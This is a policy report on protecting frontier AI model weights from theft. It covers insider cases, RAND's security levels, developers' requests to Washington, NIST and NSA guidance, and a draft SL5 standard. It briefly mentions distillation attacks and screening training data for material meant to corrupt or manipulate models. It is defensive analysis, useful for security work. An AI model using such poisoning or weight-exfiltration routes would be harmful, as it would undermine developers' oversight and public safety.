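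In August 2026 the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) that the judge then sentenced Ding to a year in prison, minus one day. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

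Ding's theft from Google is better evidence about insiders than about Chinese espionage, though writers on AI security often cite it as an example of the latter. The court found theft but no proven link to the Chinese state, and the stolen secrets concerned infrastructure, not weights. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026), yet Ding kept it up for about a year at a company known for good security. A trained agent would presumably do better. Google eventually detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (2026), but by then the documents were gone. A file of weights would be harder to remove unnoticed because it is far larger.

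Nevo used a simple calculation to show how the risk from insiders adds up. Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights and that the chief executive is 98 percent confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. This is a good argument for giving fewer people access, but the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If each employee is 99.9 percent reliable, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 percent. Nobody knows the true figure, and the calculation holds only if one employee's honesty has no bearing on another's.

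More recently, developers have warned about distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Distillation produces an imitation without using the weights, so securing them does little to prevent it. If imitations are good enough, a state has less reason to risk an operation to steal the original.

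None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state, but some experts think such thefts have happened. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights and other important intellectual property, though he thought the models of the time were not capable enough for this to be catastrophic. Arnold, discussing a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, wrote that China's intelligence capabilities probably already gave it access to model weights.

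Researchers have some reason to discount the lack of public cases of states stealing weights. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers, such as states, go undiscovered for years. Ladish added that most of the targets in leaked National Security Agency records had never been publicly identified as victims. But the public record would look much the same if no state had yet stolen any weights, so the researchers' argument relies more on how well developers are defended.

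### How secure were the developers?

Outsiders have estimated developers' security several times since 2024. In February 2024, Ladish made an "informed guess" that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, meaning they were safe from most opportunistic criminals but not fully safe from well-resourced ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was harsher later that year, writing in *Lock Down the Labs* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) that developers could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who use other people's hacking tools. That would be about SL1 on RAND's scale.

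Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people trying to make SL5 available to American developers. In May 2025 she estimated in *Security* that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind (Thiergart, 2025). She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026.

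Together these estimates, none of which is an audit, suggest slow progress towards SL3, with state attackers still well ahead. Thiergart said that developers do not publish this information and that the figures were her own assessment. Ladish had left Anthropic about two years before his talk and had discussed the subject with RAND's authors, so his view was not entirely independent of theirs. Several of these people work on the problem for a living and may be inclined to see it as serious, although outsiders would know even less. RAND was more cautious in its 2026 study of protecting AI methods, saying only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels.

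A company's own admission is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to understate its security. In 2025 Anthropic said it had put in place a standard meant to protect its weights from most attackers, but explicitly not from state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. That standard is close to RAND's SL3, and Anthropic's statement supports the outsiders' view that at least one leading developer was not claiming to be safe from a determined state.

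The case for government help relies on expert judgement about how likely a state is to try to steal model weights, how good developers' defences are, and how much SL5 would cost. The experts' best argument is that states have repeatedly broken into organisations with good security and strong reasons to protect their secrets, and nothing suggests that AI developers are better defended. This is a good reason to doubt that developers could stop a determined state, but it doesn't establish how likely a theft is or how much harm it would do. Better estimates of developers' security would have to come from people who can inspect their systems and attack them as a state would.

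## What did AI developers ask government to do?

AI developers were asking Washington to act on security a year before RAND finished its study of model theft. They asked for rules that would bind both them and their rivals, government information and expertise, public money and infrastructure, and recognition as a sector the country needs to protect. Microsoft and OpenAI started with rules, and in the spring of 2023 both wanted government to license the most advanced models.

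### Licences and security standards

In May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a blueprint for regulating AI. According to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023), the company thought existing laws and regulators could probably handle most uses of AI, but it wanted a new agency for the powerful general-purpose models that other products build on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing regime about a week earlier.

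Microsoft proposed two kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train or deploy a highly capable model. To get it, the developer might have to tell the regulator in advance about large training runs, look for dangerous abilities, and have outside experts test the model before release. The company running the data centre would need the other, which would depend on its cybersecurity, physical security and possibly compliance with export controls.

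The data-centre licence would provide most of the protection for weights. Developers would have to use licensed data centres, and the operators might report any computing that looked like a large training run, which would help the regulator find unlicensed developers. Microsoft compared this to the rule that banks must know their customers. It saw data centres as a good place to enforce the rules because highly capable models depend on them. Microsoft also wanted countries to cooperate on licensing, partly because weights are "trivial" to move across borders.

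OpenAI supported a similar scheme more tentatively the next month, in *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). It suggested that government could require licensed developers to adopt "state-of-the-art security", and that licences for computing providers could help with enforcement. It also supported registration of the most capable models and thought developers might have to disclose large training runs. If so, it wanted government to prioritise securing that information, since a register of the most advanced training runs would be worth stealing.

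Anthropic asked for binding security rules without using the word "licence". In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), its chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" in how they store their models. He testified four days after the White House announced its voluntary commitments. He treated trained models as the end of a supply chain that begins with chipmaking equipment, and described cybertheft as a way of "exporting" them.

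Amodei also wanted mandatory safety tests, which he said might slow AI development substantially. He argued that protecting the supply chain would give the United States enough of a lead to accept the delay. By this argument, weight security matters even to people who care mainly about safety testing, because a country whose rivals can steal its best models is more likely to lose its lead if it slows down. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since chip controls and protection against theft both hold back its foreign competitors.

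On the same day, Anthropic took a softer position in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), a post about how developers should protect their models. Anthropic said that many measures could start as voluntary arrangements and that "in time it may be appropriate" to make them compulsory. In the near term, it wanted government to require the AI companies and cloud providers it buys from to meet security standards.

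Anthropic expected this to work almost like a general regulation. Many developers rent computers from the same few American cloud companies, which want federal contracts. If those companies have to improve their security to keep the contracts, developers who sell nothing to government benefit too. Anthropic's precedent was a 2021 executive order on federal software purchases, after which software companies invested heavily in meeting a government framework for secure development. But a requirement on a cloud provider does little about what a developer's own staff can do with the weights.

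Anthropic's main proposal for dealing with insiders was "two-party control", under which nobody has permanent access to the most important computers. An employee who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason, and gets in for a limited time. Anthropic wanted developers to apply this to every system involved in training, hosting or deploying a frontier model, and thought even small developers could manage it. It said it was already introducing the practice, along with published standards for secure software.

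Two-party control could help because a thief would need an accomplice. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, each 98 percent likely to be trustworthy, the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is 64 percent, while the chance that at least two are is about 26 percent (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>49</sup>). The real risk from conspiracies is lower, because two dishonest employees may never find each other. But a thief can also deceive an honest colleague, and busy people approve requests without reading them closely.

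Google preferred to work through existing regulators. *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a Google paper also from May 2023 and quoted in Microsoft's blueprint, advised governments to have "sectoral regulators" update their current rules to cover AI. Google made security one of its three themes, under which it discussed preventing malicious use and working collectively against bad actors. *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, the post announcing the paper, argued that calls to halt AI development were unlikely to succeed and risked giving up much of AI's benefit.

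Meta had less reason to ask government for help guarding weights, because it released many of its own publicly. In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, it released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download, according to VentureBeat. Meta protected weights largely to keep control over whether and when to publish them.

### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

A common objection to licensing is that it protects the companies already in the lead. Much of the cost of security is fixed, since a developer needs guards, a security team and isolated computers however many customers it has. If these cost a hypothetical $100 million a year, they would take up 1 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spends $200 million. A licence that required them might keep the smaller developer out of the market while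 barely affecting the larger one.

Microsoft had a particular stake in its own proposal. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, for OpenAI's exclusive use. If only licensed data centres could host frontier models, large cloud companies like Microsoft would be among the most likely to qualify, and developers would have to rent from them or meet the same standards themselves. Microsoft also offered to help governments choose which models need a licence, write the conditions and enforce them. Governments lacked the expertise to do this alone, but accepting the offer would have let a future licence holder help set the conditions of its own licence.

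Both companies tried to answer the objection. Microsoft wrote that developers would have several licensed data-centre companies to choose from, and could build their own data centres if they met the technical standards. OpenAI wanted any new rules to let everyone "fairly compete and innovate". It also suggested requiring a licence only for models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. The requirement would therefore have applied first to the leading developers, and many newcomers might not have needed a licence while they were catching up.

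OpenAI's test makes sense for safety testing but is less suitable for preventing theft, because a model may be safe only under controls that a thief would escape. Governments might therefore want to protect the weights of a model that needed no licence under the test.

In its March 2024 comment to NTIA on published weights, OpenAI (2024) argued that when a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, checking it for catastrophic risks takes at most a small fraction of the development cost. For a small training run, it said, the same checks could use up a large part of the budget and discourage people from competing. OpenAI concluded that developers of the expensive models should do the checks and that others should not be expected to.

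This is a good answer for small developers, who would fall below any sensible threshold. It is weaker for a company about to train its first frontier model, which might have to pay for full security before it had the revenue to cover it. Protecting weights from theft by a state also costs far more than testing a model. But exempting such a company would let thieves steal a similarly capable model more easily. A government that wanted strong security without driving out newcomers would probably have to pay some of their security costs.

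OpenAI no longer asked for licences in this comment. It said it "strongly support[ed]" the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up to study and test advanced models. NTIA had asked about published weights, so omitting licences does not amount to withdrawing the idea. But Altman did not mention them in his newspaper article on AI policy that July either.

### Information, expertise and protected status

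Anthropic wanted frontier developers to cooperate with government as banks and other operators of critical infrastructure do. In *Frontier Model Security*, it suggested making these developers a special part of the information technology sector, which the government already classes as critical infrastructure. The main benefit would be a channel for developers and agencies to warn each other about well-resourced attackers.

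This request served Anthropic's interests, because the status would mark a young company as nationally important and the cooperation could begin without new obligations. It also fitted the problem best, since a company cannot buy an intelligence agency's knowledge of who is planning to break in.

Microsoft wanted the data-centre operator, the model developer and a regulator to share threat intelligence continually. The operator's licence would require it to take part, so the regulator would receive information as well as provide it. Anthropic described the exchange as a partnership and did not say what a developer would have to disclose after an attack.

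Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had shared its views on good security practice with the government and other developers. He proposed that government and outside experts take the lead in testing whether models could help people build weapons, especially where officials have specialised knowledge. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI asked government to bring together experts on AI, critical infrastructure and offensive hacking to agree on the most important AI cyber threats and build ways to test for them. Both requests were for tests of what a model could do in the wrong hands, which would not have shown a developer whether its own defences worked.

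OpenAI could also hire people with government experience. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*, noted that the company had recently put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency until early 2024, on its board's safety and security committee. But what such people know goes out of date after they leave government.

OpenAI asked government for very little in its published statements about its own security. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, it described how it protected its models but asked government for nothing on that subject (OpenAI, 2023). It hired firms to try to break into its systems, had auditors check its security against SOC 2, a common commercial standard, and paid people between $200 and $20,000 for reporting flaws.

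These are sensible measures against criminals and careless mistakes, but they are less informative about how OpenAI would fare against a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's response to the British government, *Security controls including securing model weights*, again recommended that regulators encourage strong cybersecurity.

OpenAI was more ambitious in its May 2024 post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The post began with the problem that weights must be online to be useful. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can keep it offline for years, but a developer has to decrypt a model's weights and load them onto many machines before anyone can use the model.

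OpenAI's first proposal was to give each AI chip a cryptographic identity. A developer could then encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could read them, and a thief who copied the file from storage could not use it. OpenAI also wanted data centres to separate customers so thoroughly that even the cloud company's engineers could not reach the weights. It proposed research on remote "kill switches" that would cut off a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in. Its other suggestions were security audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and continuing research into how these protections might fail.

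Most of OpenAI's proposals were work for chipmakers, cloud companies and auditors. OpenAI said it wanted to collaborate with government, industry and researchers, but did not say what it wanted government to contribute. It relied on other companies' chips and data centres, so its post was partly a list of what it needed from suppliers. Wider use of AI in cyber defence would also bring it more customers. These commercial interests do not make the proposals wrong, and the first relies on confidential computing, which RAND's experts also favoured.

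### Public money and infrastructure

Amodei asked Congress to pay for research on measuring what AI models can do, which did not include work on protecting weights. He wanted the money to go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and to a proposed National AI Research Resource, a public research programme. He argued that nobody could yet reliably find out how a model might misbehave without releasing it widely, so mandatory tests would mean little until the science improved.

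Altman wanted government to help companies build their defences. In July 2024 he argued in a *Washington Post* article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of authoritarian countries. His first recommendation was stronger security, including new ways to stop hackers from stealing "key intellectual property such as model weights and AI training data". He said American companies needed to create these defences, and that government and industry could develop them together "as quickly as possible".

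Altman's second recommendation was that policymakers work with companies to build many more data centres and power plants. The other two were clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms for AI. He also told Axios that state governments had to do more to provide data centres, power, water and manufacturing (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

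OpenAI would benefit directly from more data centres and electricity, since computing power was one of its largest costs. Altman argued that America needed both security and construction to keep its lead, but he did not link the two by, for example, offering to meet a security standard in return for faster access to power.

The article drew criticism for what it left out. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described a "general undertone" that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory safety rules, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but said he had not addressed the full scope of the problem. Later, in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power*, it claimed that he had mainly wanted more money from government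 and had made no concrete safety proposals.

That last description is too harsh, since Altman asked for partnerships and never named a sum. He also suggested, as one of several options, an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But the criticism is fair on security, because he didn't specify what level of protection developers should reach, by when, or who would pay for it.

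### Missing inspections and penalties

No developer in this group explained both who would inspect its protection of weights and what penalty it would face for failing to protect them. Microsoft came closest, because a regulator that grants licences could presumably revoke them. Amodei's "testing and auditing regime" was for the behaviour of models, and he did not say how anyone would check compliance with the cybersecurity standards he wanted. Anthropic's procurement rules carried the penalty of losing federal contracts, but its post did not say whether officials would verify a supplier's claims.

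Researchers were already discussing stronger enforcement. *Frontier AI regulation*, a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and many colleagues that OpenAI posted on its website, considered licences and enforcement powers for supervisors. But the initial safety standards in its summary covered testing, outside scrutiny and monitoring after release, and did not mention theft.

Anthropic and OpenAI also did not ask government to test their security by attacking their systems as a foreign intelligence service would, or to help screen their staff. RAND and Ladish thought these were among the tasks for which companies most needed outside help. One possible reason is that both would give officials a close view of a company's weaknesses and its employees. Developers may also have made such requests in private, where security is usually discussed. Except for the licences and mandatory standards requested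 in 2023, their public requests would have required them to spend little money and give up little independence.

### Requests since 2025

Anthropic kept at least part of its 2023 promise. Its 2025 report on the security standard for its most capable models lists two-party authorisation and limits on how fast data can leave its systems among the new measures. Its requests to government increasingly concerned China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation.

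In a framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) still addressed theft, classing the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", alongside harm from a catastrophic risk and deadly losses of control. This classification is more definite than anything in Anthropic's 2023 post, because it treats theft as a public safety matter even before anyone misuses the model.

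OpenAI continued to press for infrastructure in September 2025, when OpenAI (2025) complained that slow permitting kept the United States from building factories as fast as other countries and urged the country to start by producing more of its own energy. OpenAI also planned to run its models in more countries. It promised, in a separate document on security abroad, to control access tightly and conduct a review before deploying each new model, since some models might be too risky for some sites. In 2026, *Collective cyberdefense* asked governments to share threat intelligence that defenders can act on and to fund cyber defence. OpenAI wanted the money to go first to essential services that cannot afford to protect themselves, such as hospitals and water utilities, so the request was more about the victims of AI-assisted attacks than the safety of OpenAI's weights.

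Meta was still arguing for wide access. In July 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available AI as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, Axios reported. His argument is close to the old objection to licensing. By then Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*. Amodei denied ever wanting to ban such models, but said that all models, open or closed, should pass safety tests before release. Published models this close to the frontier make a private one less worth stealing, which may be part of the reason Anthropic was focusing more on chips and distillation.

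## Who should write the technical standard for protecting weights?

When Amodei asked the Senate in 2023 for "stringent cybersecurity standards", there was no established standard for model weights. A technical standard is a published set of security requirements that an organisation can be checked against. Once it exists, an auditor can test for it, a customer can ask for it in a contract, and a legislature can make it compulsory. Whoever writes the standard decides which attackers a developer has to stop and how much the developer may leave out.

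The government had several agencies to choose from. NIST writes the security standards that civilian agencies follow, and it housed the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) know more than NIST about live attacks. Companies could also write a standard themselves.

### Goals or instructions

Security frameworks can be flexible, asking each organisation to work out what it needs to protect and how well, or prescriptive, listing the measures to take. If a flexible framework tells developers to limit access to weights in proportion to the risk, one company could let 20 people copy them and another 500, and both could honestly claim to comply. RAND's SL3 allows no more than 20 people, a limit an auditor can check by counting.

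NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to security, is flexible. RAND noted that such frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels, which made it easier for organisations to fit security to their needs. Prescriptive standards tend to cover narrower subjects. FIPS 140-3, one of RAND's examples, applies only to encryption modules, which have enough in common for one set of requirements to suit them.

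RAND thought it was reasonable to give companies flexibility when they were mainly protecting their own profits. But without a shared idea of the attacker, companies can arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of good security, which is a problem when much of the harm from a theft falls on the public. Prescribing a list of measures also has risks, because a company may follow the list and neglect a weakness peculiar to its own systems. Such lists also go out of date, and RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly.

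RAND's five levels are a compromise that leans towards prescription, since RAND sets a goal for each level but only suggests how to reach it. RAND hoped the levels would help developers and officials understand each other. By 2024 several developers had published policies promising security in proportion to a model's dangers, but according to RAND these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for it.

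RAND did not offer the levels as a compliance standard, and some entries are too vague to serve as one. The overview of SL4, for example, calls for "significant investment in advanced security systems", which an auditor could not check without more detail. The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which mattered most, so there is no agreed way to judge a company that has implemented nine-tenths of the list. RAND suggested using the lists to identify developers that consistently fall short, while allowing for those that reach the same goal in other ways.

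### What existing federal standards cover

At each level from SL2 up, RAND included a standard or set of rules that government had already written for another purpose.

| Existing standard | Purpose | Where RAND used it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from NIST | Reducing flaws in software while a company builds it | SL2 |
| SP 800-171, from NIST | Protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems | SL3 |
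| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Level 3, from the Pentagon | Checking that defence contractors protect such information, at the programme's most demanding level | SL3, as a future step |
| FedRAMP High, from the federal cloud approval programme | Approving cloud services for the government's most sensitive unclassified data | SL4 |
| Rules for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information | Protecting the most sensitive classified material | SL5 |

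A developer can meet one of these standards and still fall short of the matching security level. At SL4, RAND listed FedRAMP High alongside physical limits on output, confidential computing and four independent layers of defence, and a company could pass a FedRAMP assessment without having any of the other three.

SP 800-171, CMMC and FedRAMP protect information that belongs to the government or that a company handles for the government, whereas the weights of a frontier model usually belong to the developer. A cloud company could have FedRAMP High approval for the service it sells to federal agencies while storing a developer's weights in another part of its business that no federal assessor had examined.

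The general standards require access limits, encryption and logs, all of which would help protect weights. But they were not written with AI hardware or very large files in mind, so they did not consider how quickly someone could copy several terabytes out of a building, or whether an AI chip can prevent the computer it is plugged into from reading the chip's memory.

### NIST's two documents of July 2024

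NIST's first detailed advice on protecting weights came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which told the agency to adapt its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to AI. The federal software purchasing rules that Anthropic had cited as a precedent were based on the same framework. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) added the task of protecting weights from unauthorised access and modification, and gave it their highest priority rating.

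Under this task, developers should keep weights apart from training data, watch continuously for tampering (and for leaks, if the model is private), and give people and programs only the access they need. Depending on the risk, they should add measures such as encryption, approval by more than one person, or machines with no network connection. Elsewhere in the document, Booth and colleagues recommended that developers permit only indirect access to weights and suggested considering a ban on all human access, which goes further than RAND's SL3.

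However, a developer could follow this guidance while doing little of what it recommends. Booth and colleagues described it as a starting point and "not a checklist", and they expected companies to weigh cost and feasibility and omit what did not suit them. They also excluded the deployment and operation of AI systems, as the original framework had. The guidance therefore covers training and testing, but not the period when a model is serving customers and copies of its weights may be running on many machines.

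In the same month, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft guide known as NIST AI 800-1, which made preventing theft one of seven objectives. The institute wanted developers to address theft before training a model. A developer would forecast how dangerous the planned model might be and estimate how likely each kind of attacker was to steal it. If the combined risk exceeded what the company had decided to tolerate, the company would change its plans or halt development until its security improved.

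This is a demanding idea, and the order makes sense, because strong security can take years to build and a new model is worth stealing as soon as it works. Its weakness is that each company decides how much risk to tolerate. If two developers both put the chance of losing a planned model at a hypothetical 10 percent, one that tolerates 5 percent would postpone training, one that tolerates 15 percent would go ahead, and both would be following the draft. Companies also estimate the risk themselves, and one in a hurry has a reason to estimate low. Attack tests would help keep the estimates accurate, but the institute only asked developers to consider them.

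The institute named a few security measures, such as limiting staff access and guarding against the copying of very large amounts of data. It otherwise suggested that developers consider adopting existing government and international standards. The American standards set no level of protection for weights, and Booth and colleagues left the level to each company's judgement of the risk. Neither of NIST's documents specified whether a developer's security should be able to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

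The institute released a second draft in January 2025. According to NIST, the draft drew on comments from more than 70 experts and again set out voluntary practices.

### Advice from the cyber agencies

Agencies that deal with hackers every day had published advice earlier. In November 2023, 23 agencies from 18 countries, including the NSA and FBI, signed *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced with CISA. Seventeen outside organisations contributed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, RAND and CSET. CSET's contribution was to general guidance on AI security, and does not show whom it would have picked to write a standard for weights.

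The agencies wrote mainly for companies that build products on AI models. A weights file from an outside source may contain malicious code, so the agencies advised these companies to scan it and run the model in isolation. They also told companies to identify which of their models represent a large investment and keep track of where those models are. The guidelines include protection against attackers who acquire a model's weights, according to a summary by LRQA, which certifies companies against security standards.

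The NSA published more specific advice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), which it wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries. A short section on weights recommends keeping them in a separate, highly restricted part of the network or in a hardware security module, turning off unneeded communication hardware, and guarding against signals that leak from equipment. Another section calls for two-person control over access. Several of these measures resemble ones that RAND placed at SL4 a month later.

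But the advice was for organisations running AI systems that others had developed. The NSA intended it for the owners of national security systems and for defence contractors. OpenAI and Anthropic could have followed it too, but they would have been suppliers to these readers. The NSA probably knew more about state hackers than any other agency, and it had written for AI developers' customers first.

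A few days before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a collection of practices for frontier developers to consider. In a related policy paper, it counted securing model weights among the "key underpinnings" of a system's safety. Six companies published their own safety policies for the summit. In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government made clear that the practices it had collected were not policy that anyone had to enact. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, also from the UK government, later proposed a voluntary code of practice and a technical standard covering all kinds of AI, including frontier models.

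### Asking NIST for SL4 and SL5

By the end of 2024, developers had plenty of official advice, but NIST and the cyber agencies had not specified what protecting weights from a state would require. In March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked the White House to have NIST do so. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) called for standards for model weights equivalent to RAND's SL4 and SL5, and further standards for training data and algorithms. It also proposed that NIST work with CISA and the NSA on separate standards for securing AI systems in general. These would cover deployment, which Booth and colleagues had left out, and AI agents.

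The institute argued that American agencies had often written frameworks that industry later adopted, as with encryption, and that rival countries were trying to shape international standards for new technologies. Like IFP, it thought companies might need government help to stop state hackers.

The best reason to involve the NSA is that public evidence is incomplete. According to RAND's experts, most top-level state attacks stay secret, so NIST would be guessing at much of what an SL5 standard had to withstand if it relied on public evidence alone. The NSA could correct those guesses, but it might be unable to explain its reasons, and companies would find it hard to challenge a costly requirement whose justification was secret. NIST is better suited to leading the work because it publishes drafts and takes comments, as it did with AI 800-1.

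Another difficulty with an SL5 standard is that RAND had said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The institute wanted government to prioritise research on the missing technology alongside the standard. A standard that nobody can meet may still help chipmakers and data-centre builders decide what to design, but it would work poorly as a requirement for staying in business.

RAND returned to the subject in 2025. It studied seven existing security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared several possible authorities. One of these authorities was a new institute in the Commerce Department, which would draw on any standards NIST wrote. RAND thought the institute could set the most demanding requirements, including protection against states, if Congress gave it the power. The institute would require some fixed measures, set outcomes that companies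 could reach in their own way, and adjust both to the risk.

Another proposal was to extend FedRAMP to cover AI developers that sell to government, with three tiers of requirements based on how sensitive the data was and how much harm a failure could do. This arrangement makes sense for protecting an agency's files. It may fit weights less well, because a stolen frontier model is equally dangerous whether the agency used it for routine paperwork or intelligence work.

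An industry consortium was the third possible author. Developers know which measures their researchers will tolerate, and RAND thought they might comply more sincerely with rules they had helped to write. It also expected those rules to be weaker, since a voluntary body has to keep its members from leaving. Without a consortium, RAND thought government and industry could still work together on standards voluntarily, but that security would then be uneven across the industry.

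### A draft from outside government

A nonprofit did produce a draft standard for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, whose technical group had grown to about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers and government security specialists. The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they may not agree with everything in it.

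Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements as an "overlay" on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay adds instructions for a particular use and fills in the blanks that many of the controls contain. For example, one control requires two people to authorise certain commands but leaves each organisation to decide which commands. Thiergart and colleagues direct attention to operations involving protected weights or the keys that encrypt them, and require at least one of the two people to hold the company's highest internal clearance. These additions turn a flexible catalogue into a fairly prescriptive standard, and an organisation that already uses the catalogue can see exactly what is new.

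The protected models sit on a network with no connection to the outside. Machines on this network that directly handle the weights are grouped into "weight enclaves", which run only code the company has tested and signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave, though they can experiment more freely elsewhere on the network. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection prevents anyone from sending the weights out over it. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

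These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, since the sites normally exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates once a day on physical drives, but call the idea speculative. They say it is an open question whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against attack by a state. An isolated network also cannot serve outside customers. Their main example is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal work than for sale.

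The first version covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to keep their memory private, and makers of commercial AI chips do not claim that their products withstand physical attack. New security features take years to design into hardware, so the task force started early, and developers have to press their suppliers long before they need the features.

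The draft requires developers to screen all incoming data for material meant to corrupt or manipulate their models, but it acknowledges that even the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It also requires developers to hold new data in a separate area until it passes screening, and to invest in better detection.

The draft also shows that a private author cannot supply an outside authority to check companies' decisions. Its rules for buildings borrow from those that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets, but they give the government's role to the company. The company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the site, and the company's own clearances replace official ones. Each developer also sets the capability threshold above which its models need SL5 protection. A company could therefore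 set a threshold that none of its models reach, or approve a site that an independent inspector would fail. An outside authority could take over both decisions without changing most of the technical requirements.

NIST has begun writing overlays for AI based on the same catalogue, though it does not require anyone to use them. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and took initial comments until February 2026 on an outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI (models that classify or forecast). In the outline, NIST (2026) assumed that readers already had its "moderate impact" set of controls in place. That starting point is below the standard that RAND included at SL4, although an overlay can add a great deal to it. Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, plan to build on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, which include FedRAMP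 High.

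## What threat intelligence should government share with developers?

A technical standard lists defences that may take a developer years to build. The developer also needs threat intelligence, which is information about current attackers, their methods and the signs they leave, in a form that defenders can act on. Developers gather some of this themselves, but intelligence agencies probably know the most about state hackers, and much of what they know is secret.

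### How a secret warning reaches a company

In its 2025 study of how to govern AI security, RAND used the example of a phishing campaign to trace a warning from the intelligence agencies to developers and back. In such a campaign, attackers send deceptive messages to a company's staff to steal passwords or plant malicious software.

An agency first has to learn about the campaign, perhaps by intercepting the hackers' messages. Agencies can't watch everything, so this depends partly on the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ranks the subjects that American agencies collect information on. If threats to AI companies rank low, agencies may not be looking for them.

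An intelligence agency's full report might reveal how it got the information. Analysts therefore write a "tearline", a version that leaves out sensitive sources so that people without security clearances can read it. For a phishing campaign, the tearline might list the web addresses the attackers use and describe their messages.

A lead federal agency then passes the tearline to developers' security teams, which search their email and network records for "indicators of compromise", traces such as a suspicious web address or known malicious software. A team that finds any can block the address, isolate affected computers and change stolen passwords.

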